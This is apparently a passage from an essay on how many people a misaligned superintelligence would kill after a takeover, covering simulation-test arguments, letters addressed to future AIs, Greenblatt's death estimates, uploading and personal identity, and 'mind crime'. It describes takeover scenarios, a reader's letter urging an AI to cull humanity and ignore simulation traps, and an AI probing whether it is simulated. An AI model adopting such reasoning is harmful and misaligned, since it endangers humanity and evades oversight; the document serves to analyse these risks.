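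But he offered no evidence for any of the four numbers, and his open letter to AI gives a much higher chance of being in a simulation, probably above 50%. Half of the 2% also comes from aliens, who might be satisfied with scans. The biggest problem is that the sum leaves out the chance that sparing people would make things worse for the AI, for example if the testers wanted it to kill them.

Michael Vassar raised a form of this objection in a comment on Nelson's list, saying that an AI might conclude it was more likely to be in some other kind of simulation. In a more recent debate, one participant argued that an AI would be justified in leaving a gap in its solar collectors if the probability that it was being tested on whether it would spare its creators was above half a billionth. Another replied that somebody might instead be testing designs for solar collectors, choosing an AI for a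 video game, or looking for the most efficient way to get rid of humanity, and that the AI couldn't tell which from inside the simulation.

Most of these alternatives don't cancel the reason to spare people, because they barely conflict with it. In a test of solar collectors, an AI would lose half a billionth of its score by leaving a gap for the Earth. That loss would matter only if the testers kept just the single best design. The reason would be fully cancelled only if some tests rewarded killing people as often and as much as others rewarded sparing them.

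There is a modest reason to think tests of kindness are more common. A civilisation that had survived building its own AI would want to know which AIs spare their makers, and might reward those that do. An AI that had killed its makers might also simulate history to learn about aliens, but it would have no obvious reason to reward the simulated AIs for killing anyone. This is a guess about the motives of unknown beings, so an AI might reasonably give it little weight.

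### Would scanning everyone pass?

An AI that took seriously the possibility that it was being tested would try to pass using the fewest resources, and scanning everyone before letting them die might seem to be a way to do that. In Nelson's version of the test, the AI fails if it destroys humanity. The examiner would have to decide whether humanity had been destroyed if scans of everyone were stored. An examiner testing whether the AI respects people's wishes would fail it for scanning people who objected, but one testing only whether it would throw away something irreplaceable might pass it.

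Keeping people alive would satisfy both examiners. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in a test, that half of the possible examiners would reject scans, and that passing is worth a millionth of its resources. Keeping people alive instead of scanning them is then worth

0.01 × 0.5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>−9</sup>

of its resources, about 300 times the cost of an extra month's delay. With these numbers a scan is a false economy. If the chance of a test were one in 100,000, though, the AI would do better to use scans.

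The test might not protect everybody. An examiner who checked only whether humanity still existed might be satisfied with 10,000 people in a reserve. Also, if the AI is in a test, the people around it are already simulations, so scanning them would replace one program with another. The examiner could still object if the people had wanted to carry on as they were.

The protection might not last either. Nelson reports a suggestion he received by email, that an AI could check whether it was in a simulation by using more and more computing power to see if it ran out. A tester could fake one planet far more easily than a galaxy full of working machines. After colonising a few thousand stars, the AI might decide that nobody would run so large a test and that it could do as it liked. Fortunately, people would by then be using a negligible share of its resources.

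### Letters to a future AI

Some writers have addressed these arguments to the AI itself. Turchin's letter is the most thorough, with around 40 arguments for sparing humanity. He expects any AI trying to improve itself to read whatever people have written about AI, and he worries that much of it reads like instructions for taking over the world. He wrote the letter for a young AI that can still learn from it, and estimates that publishing it raises humanity's chance of survival by about one percentage point.

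Turchin also describes earlier attempts to influence future AIs. J. Storrs Hall opened a 2007 book with a letter urging future AIs to keep the conscience their makers had given them, because it would help them cooperate with one another. The artist George Widener makes intricate pictures out of numbers. He thinks only a future AI will be able to solve these pictures, and he hopes they will entertain it enough that it will want to keep humans alive.

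Other people later published a similar letter for a general audience, and one reader replied with a letter to AI that argues for killing most people. The reader argues that a few thousand humans would be enough for any use an AI might discover, just as conserving sloths doesn't require a billion sloths. He or she recommends keeping these humans in a space station, where the AI could switch off the life support if they misbehaved. The reader also dismisses the arguments about traps and simulations as religion aimed at machines, and says an AI should risk ignoring them because it will never be free if it gives in to them.

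The reply's advice about simulations is weak because the test requires an AI to give up perhaps a billionth of its resources, not its freedom.

None of these letters seems likely to change a superintelligence's mind, because it could think of the same arguments itself, along with the best replies to them. A less capable AI might be easier to persuade, but the letter recommending the space station could also persuade it.

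### How many people would die?

Taking these reasons together, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, and he puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. In his Redwood Research post, he calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but he shows how he got the numbers.

He begins with industry, which would kill everyone if the AI had no motive to prevent it. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive, from kindness or trade. There is then about a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, perhaps because the AI is impatient or is racing its rivals. This gives

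0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

or roughly a 70% chance that people survive the industrial expansion. He raises this to 75%, because the AI might have a much stronger motive or might not want to expand quickly. He then adds two other causes of death:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Effect short of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Another 14% or so of people die on average |
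| The AI actively wants people dead, or does something as bad to them | 4% | Another 4% chance of deaths on a huge scale |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry hasn't already killed everyone | Brings average deaths from this cause to 25% |
| All causes | About 25% | About 35% of people die |

A 25% chance of extinction and a 35% loss of people in the other 75% of cases each add about 25% to the expected loss, for a total of about half of all people.

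Greenblatt counts an unwanted upload as a death if the person would still object to it after thinking it over. Scanning everyone against their will and letting their bodies die would therefore count as extinction, even if the AI ran the emulations forever. His 25% estimate already includes the outcome that the replacement argument predicts.

In an earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered this to about 20%. Levin thinks an average is misleading here because the outcome would be either relatively few deaths or extinction, much as airliner accidents mostly kill nobody or everybody. He estimates that, on average, about 89% of people would die if AIs took over.

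Greenblatt and Soares disagree mainly about the 85% chance of a slight motive. Greenblatt thinks an AI could easily acquire a slight respect for people's wishes, and that trade could supply a motive if kindness didn't. Soares argues that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. If the chance were 12%, close to what Greenblatt's sceptical reader allowed, and everything else stayed the same, people's chance of surviving the industrial expansion would be reduced to about 10%.

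Soares and Greenblatt disagree much less about scans. Soares would call it death if an AI stored someone's brain state and sold it to aliens, and Greenblatt would usually agree if the person hadn't wanted it. Neither thinks the exact number of deaths should change what people do now. Greenblatt says it shouldn't matter much whether the expected figure is 25% or 90%. Soares hasn't tried hard to work out whether an alien zoo is more likely than oblivion, because he thinks humanity would lose far more by losing the rest of the universe.

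## Would the people who were scanned have survived?

If an AI scanned everyone against their will and ran the scans forever, Greenblatt would call it extinction, while someone who thinks an emulation is the same person might call it forced relocation. The AI would get the same information either way, so whether the people survived wouldn't affect its plans unless it cared what people want or expected an examiner or a buyer to care. It does affect how bad we should consider the outcome, and whether "everyone dies" describes it fairly.

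In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) splits the question in two. Would an emulation be conscious, meaning that it has experiences such as seeing red or feeling pain? If so, would it be the person whose brain the AI scanned? The second question is easier to follow if we assume for now that emulations are conscious.

### The same person, or someone exactly similar?

In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit tells a story about a machine that scans his brain and body and destroys them. It sends the blueprint to Mars, where another machine builds a replica of him out of new matter. In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit reports that some people regard this as just the fastest way to travel, while others think the traveller dies and a replica wakes up. He explains the disagreement by separating two meanings of "same". Two white billiard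 balls can be the same in the sense of being exactly alike, but they are still two balls. Both sides agree that the replica is exactly like Parfit but disagree about whether it is him.

Some philosophers think a person survives only as long as their brain or living body does. On this view, an AI that slices up a brain to scan it kills the person, however good the emulation is. Others think a person survives as long as their psychology continues, which means that their memories, plans and character persist, with earlier mental states causing later ones in the right way. On this view, an emulation might well be the same person.

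Exact similarity can't be enough by itself. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same experiences. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. He builds an argument against uploading from a similar case, in which a harmless scan leaves a man called Dave alive alongside his emulation, DigiDave:

1. If Dave's body is still alive, DigiDave is not Dave.
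2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan kills Dave's body either.

Therefore Dave doesn't survive a scan that kills him.

The first premise is hard to deny, because the man with the body would naturally keep Dave's house and friends. Some philosophers deny the second because they think a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. That would be the body if it lived and DigiDave if it didn't. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happened to somebody else, which seems odd.

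Chalmers thinks the best reply for an optimist about uploading comes from Parfit, who denied that identity is what we should care about. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) explains that for Parfit, what matters for survival is that someone in the future is psychologically connected to or continuous with you, a link he called Relation R. One person can have this relation to two different people, even though they can't be identical to both. Dave could therefore have what matters in survival through both his body and DigiDave.

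Parfit (1987) applied this to what he called the Branch-Line Case, in which the scanner copies him without destroying his brain and body but damages his heart. While talking to his replica, he learns that he will soon die. The replica promises to look after his children and finish his book. Parfit accepted that he should therefore regard this prospect as about as good as ordinary survival.

The replacement argument leads to a similar case if the AI's scanner is harmless. The AI scans the woman in Lagos, she goes home, and a month later the AI lets her die. Most people in her position would be terrified, and telling them about the file would not help much. Parfit would say that the terror is a mistake, though he would accept that she loses her last month, because the file contains nothing from it.

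Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare question Parfit's reasoning. Parfit compares the replica to artificial eyes, which are as good as natural ones if they let you see, whatever causes the seeing. According to the notes, causes sometimes matter a great deal. If someone says "I love you", you care whether they said it out of love or to avoid hurting your feelings. Parfit's comparison doesn't show whether survival is more like seeing or more like being told "I love you". I find this objection persuasive, but it leaves that question open, so it doesn't show that the woman in Lagos would be right to be afraid.

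### Replacing a brain slowly

Chalmers also gives an argument for survival. Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months, no biological brain is left. It's hard to believe that any one operation killed him, because each changed so little and he noticed nothing. If none of them did, he is still alive at the end. Now suppose the surgeons work faster, taking hours, then minutes, then seconds, until they replace everything at once. If he survives when it takes a few seconds, it's hard to see why he wouldn't survive when it's instant.

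Arguments made of many small steps can go wrong. Pulling out one hair never makes a man bald, but pulling out all of them does. Dave might likewise survive less and less with each operation, though Chalmers points out that our brains replace their own matter over the years and nobody thinks this is slowly killing us. He thinks a stronger reply is that the intermediate stages matter. If carpenters replace a ship's planks one at a time, most people would say it is still the same ship, but a copy built from scratch is a new one.

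Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual replacement. He leans towards thinking a person would also survive an all-at-once upload, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo one. Other philosophers think going slowly makes no difference, because gradual replacement still destroys the brain.

A misaligned AI would probably preserve people's brains and slice them up to scan them, a method Chalmers trusts less than gradual replacement. Gradual replacement requires a tiny device to learn the behaviour of each neuron in a working brain and then take that neuron's place. An AI that wants only the information has no reason to go to that trouble.

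### What philosophers answered

In 2020, Chalmers and David Bourget asked philosophers around the world 100 questions, one of which was whether someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation survives or dies. About 1,800 philosophers completed the survey, 23% of those invited, and roughly 1,000 gave a view on this question. *2020 PhilPapers Survey results* breaks the answers down by specialism:

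| Group | Number who answered | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 1,016 | 27% | 54% |
| Philosophers of mind | 91 | 34% | 52% |
| Philosophers of cognitive science | 37 | 35% | 51% |
| Philosophers of computing | 19 | 47% | 42% |
| Decision theorists | 12 | 42% | 8% |

Another 5% of all philosophers thought the question was too unclear to answer, and 4% thought there was no fact of the matter. The strikingly hopeful result among decision theorists, 42%, represents only five of 12 people.

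More philosophers chose the psychological view of identity (44%) than the biological view (19%), so we might expect more of them to think that an emulated person survives. Some of them may doubt that a computer could be conscious. Answers to the question about Parfit's machine, which builds a living body, were much closer, at 35% for survival and 40% for death. The comparison is rough because some people answered only one of the two questions.

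In the vote, twice as many people who have studied the subject thought uploading is death as thought it is survival. That can't settle whether the woman in Lagos would survive. Respondents also weren't told whether the replacement was gradual, or whether the emulation would have a life afterwards.

### Stored, run once, copied, or given a life

What the AI does with the scan matters at least as much as the theory of identity:

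| What the AI does with the scan | If survival requires the original brain | If psychological continuity is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Stores it and never runs it | The person is dead | The person never wakes, which is as good as dead |
| Runs it once for a ten-minute experiment | The person is dead, and someone similar lives for ten minutes | The person gets ten more minutes |
| Runs many copies | The person is dead, and there are many similar people | The person has many successors, and can't be identical to all of them |
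| Runs one emulation and gives it a decent life | The person is dead, and someone similar lives well | The person has survived |

Chalmers thinks that someone hopeful about uploading could compare a person rebuilt later from a stored scan to someone waking from a long coma. But if nobody ever runs the scan, the person never wakes up, so someone hopeful about uploading should value a stored scan according to the chance that somebody will run it and the life that would follow.

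The ten-minute experiment is probably the most relevant case for the replacement argument, because an AI that runs emulations to get answers has no reason to keep one running once it has them. Suppose it runs the novelist's scan 1,000 times for ten minutes each. The runs add up to about a week of thinking, but nobody experiences the whole week, because the emulation starts each run from the original scan, with no memory of the other runs, and is stopped after ten minutes. Even if psychological continuity is all that matters, this is a very poor kind of survival.

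Being emulated is a serious alternative to staying alive only if the emulation has a decent life, and wanting information gives the AI no reason to provide one.

### Which of these count as death in the debate?

Greenblatt doesn't count an upload as a death if the person would accept it on reflection, and he applies a similar test to people who keep their bodies. If the AI rewired someone's brain to make them approve of it, he would count that as a death even though the body was still alive. He also agreed that a paused upload that never runs again is dead. But he thinks running a few uploads would use so little of an AI's resources that it would run them if it had any motive at all.

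The test of what people would accept on reflection is hard to apply. If the emulation is the one reflecting, it will probably approve, since it remembers being the original and feels as though it survived. If the original has to approve, the AI must predict how someone it is about to kill would answer. Greenblatt called such cases messy, though he doesn't think they make much difference to his estimates. Someone who disagreed with him about what most people would say suggested polling the public.

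Soares expects most versions of the alien sale to include a step that people would call death, but he thinks the ordinary idea of death is hard to apply here. For example, the AI might sell several copies of you, you might first run in an alien zoo billions of years from now, or the aliens might distort your mind before they restore you. He treats the questions these cases raise as a side issue that doesn't need a caveat when warning people about AI.

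Others have argued about whether the public would care. Sotala thinks most reasonable people would consider "some humans survive as brain scans, perhaps cruelly treated" equivalent to everyone being killed, or worse. Another participant answered that it matters a good deal if people might instead get a solar system or two and live decent lives there. These claims are compatible, because Sotala was talking about scans and the other participant about living people, or at least people with lives. A third participant said roughly that the average person would be much more alarmed by brain states on a hard drive than by survivors who carry on under AI surveillance. That seems right to me, so "the AI might not kill literally everyone" can be badly misleading if the speaker is thinking of stored brain states.

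### Mind crime

An emulation could matter morally even if it isn't the person whose brain the AI scanned, because it could be conscious and the AI could make it suffer. Bostrom suggested the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does within its own computations, for example by creating conscious beings there and mistreating them. Such harm need not affect anything outside the computer.

Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article on a website about AI alignment, describes how this could happen without malice. If an AI needs to predict people accurately, its best model of a person may be detailed enough to be a person. It could also create alien minds by simulating other civilisations to work out what it might meet in space. The AI need not stop at one model per person. If it modelled 1,000 versions of each of the eight billion people now alive in that much detail, it would create eight trillion minds,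 roughly 70 times the number of humans who have ever lived.

Iain M. Banks called a similar difficulty the Simming Problem in *The Hydrogen Sonata*, one of his novels about the Culture, a civilisation run by benevolent superintelligences. In the novel, equations can predict how crowds and governments will react to most things, but sometimes the only way to get a useful answer is to simulate individuals, each with a personality. These individuals hope and suffer much as the originals do, so switching off the simulation afterwards amounts to genocide. Most civilisations in the book therefore avoid making such simulations or commit to running them indefinitely. Some think a sudden, painless end is acceptable, and a few create and delete whole worlds without hesitation.

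*The Hydrogen Sonata* also contains an argument that the beings who run simulations are probably kind, because cruelty goes with stupidity. Nexon (2012), in *Dan Nexon on The Hydrogen Sonata*, notes that Banks then casts doubt on this comforting idea. He also points out that one of the Minds cites the lives in a particular simulation to show that even the least important simulated life matters, and later decides to shut that simulation down. If intelligence and motivation can vary independently, as Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue, we can't count on a misaligned superintelligence to be kinder than that Mind.

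The essay *AI Needs Us?* gives the Simming Problem as another reason an AI wouldn't replace us with simulations. But an ethical problem would deter an AI only if it cared about ethics. One commenter on the essay replied that surviving in simulations would still leave humans powerless and could involve large-scale suffering.

### How detailed would a simulation have to be?

Coarse simulations are much less likely to contain anyone. Hardly anyone thinks SimCity's citizens suffer in traffic jams, and an equation that predicts how many drivers will crash next year doesn't simulate any individual driver. If an AI could answer most of its questions with coarse simulations, it might create few or no conscious minds.

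Nobody knows how detailed a model of a person must be before it is a person itself. Arbital suggests that an efficient AI might assign probabilities to a range of possible people rather than ever model one exact person. Even so, the calculation might include enough of what goes on in a mind to be conscious. It could leave out the individual neurons and still be a person, though perhaps not the person it was meant to predict.

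An AI that cared about this would want what Yudkowsky calls a nonperson predicate, a test that sorts programs into "definitely not a person" and "don't know". The test may put harmless programs in the second group, but it must never put a person in the first. It must also put some programs that predict people well enough in the first group, or the AI couldn't use it. The test can't involve running a program and asking it how it feels, because any harm would already have begun.

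### Can a computer be conscious at all?

Everything so far about suffering assumes that a program can be conscious, which some philosophers deny. They think consciousness depends on biology, so a simulated brain has no experiences, just as a simulated stomach digests no food. If they are right, a scanned person would not survive as an emulation, and the emulation could not suffer, even if it acted as though it did.

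The philosopher John Searle raised a related objection. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to those that come in. The replies look fluent to people outside, but Searle argued that following rules about symbols doesn't produce understanding, in the man or in a computer. In the 2020 survey, 67% of philosophers agreed that there is no understanding in this case, and 18% disagreed. The example is about understanding rather than pain, so it doesn't directly show that an emulation can't suffer.

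Chalmers thinks consciousness, like being a computer, depends only on how the parts of a system affect one another. A simulated brain could therefore be conscious, just as a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. His argument again uses the gradual replacement of a brain. If the final result isn't conscious, consciousness must have vanished suddenly or faded along the way. It would be strange for the replacement of one neuron to switch it off. If it faded, someone partway through would be missing half their experiences but would still behave normally and sincerely insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds this implausible, so he concludes that consciousness stays throughout.

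The weak point is that the person's report that nothing has changed is no evidence. The new parts do exactly what the old ones did, so the person would say this whether or not anything had changed. Chalmers also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything a neuron does, which Penrose would dispute. Still, nobody can explain how neurons produce experience either, and Chalmers is right that we know of no principled reason why they could and silicon couldn't. In the 2020 survey, 39% of philosophers thought some future AI systems would be conscious and 27% rejected the idea, so confidence on either side seems premature.

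The hope of surviving as an emulation and the danger of mind crime both depend on whether emulations are conscious. If they aren't, nobody can survive or suffer as one. If they are, some people might survive, but the AI could also hurt them. Chalmers gives the example of an intelligence agency that simulates people with complete brains to see how they react to torture. The agency would get its results either way, but this is horrific if the simulated people are conscious and may be acceptable if they aren't.

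### Worse off than the dead

An indifferent AI would be in the same position as that agency. It might fully understand that people object to what it is doing. In a comment on Arbital's article, Christiano argued that a basic grasp of what people object to would be enough for an AI that cared about our views to avoid the worst offences, even without a finished theory of consciousness. The AI in the replacement argument may be able to reason this way but has no motive to, and Christiano thought such an AI would be catastrophic for other reasons too.

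The superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be cruel. Many of its questions would be harmless, such as what somebody remembers of their childhood, but it might also want to know how people behave when they are frightened, ill or bereaved. Suppose it tests fire exits by putting 10,000 emulated people through 1,000 versions of a ten-minute fire. If they are conscious, they would experience about 190 years of terror in total. Even if there is only a one-in-ten chance that they are conscious, the expected total is 19 years.

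Such experiments would probably use only a small share of the scans, for the same reason that the AI would need to keep only a small living population. The other scans would sit unused, and the people they were taken from would be dead. A few thousand could fare much worse, and the biological view of identity, even if true, wouldn't help them, because the emulation in the fire would still remember a woman's life in Lagos and believe it was her.

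Death would put a person beyond the AI's reach, but the AI, or anyone it sold a copy to, could use a scan for as long as the file existed. One reader of Greenblatt's post guessed that many religious people would rather die, especially if it didn't hurt much, than be uploaded and traded to aliens to be kept in a zoo. People who don't expect an afterlife could reasonably make the same choice.
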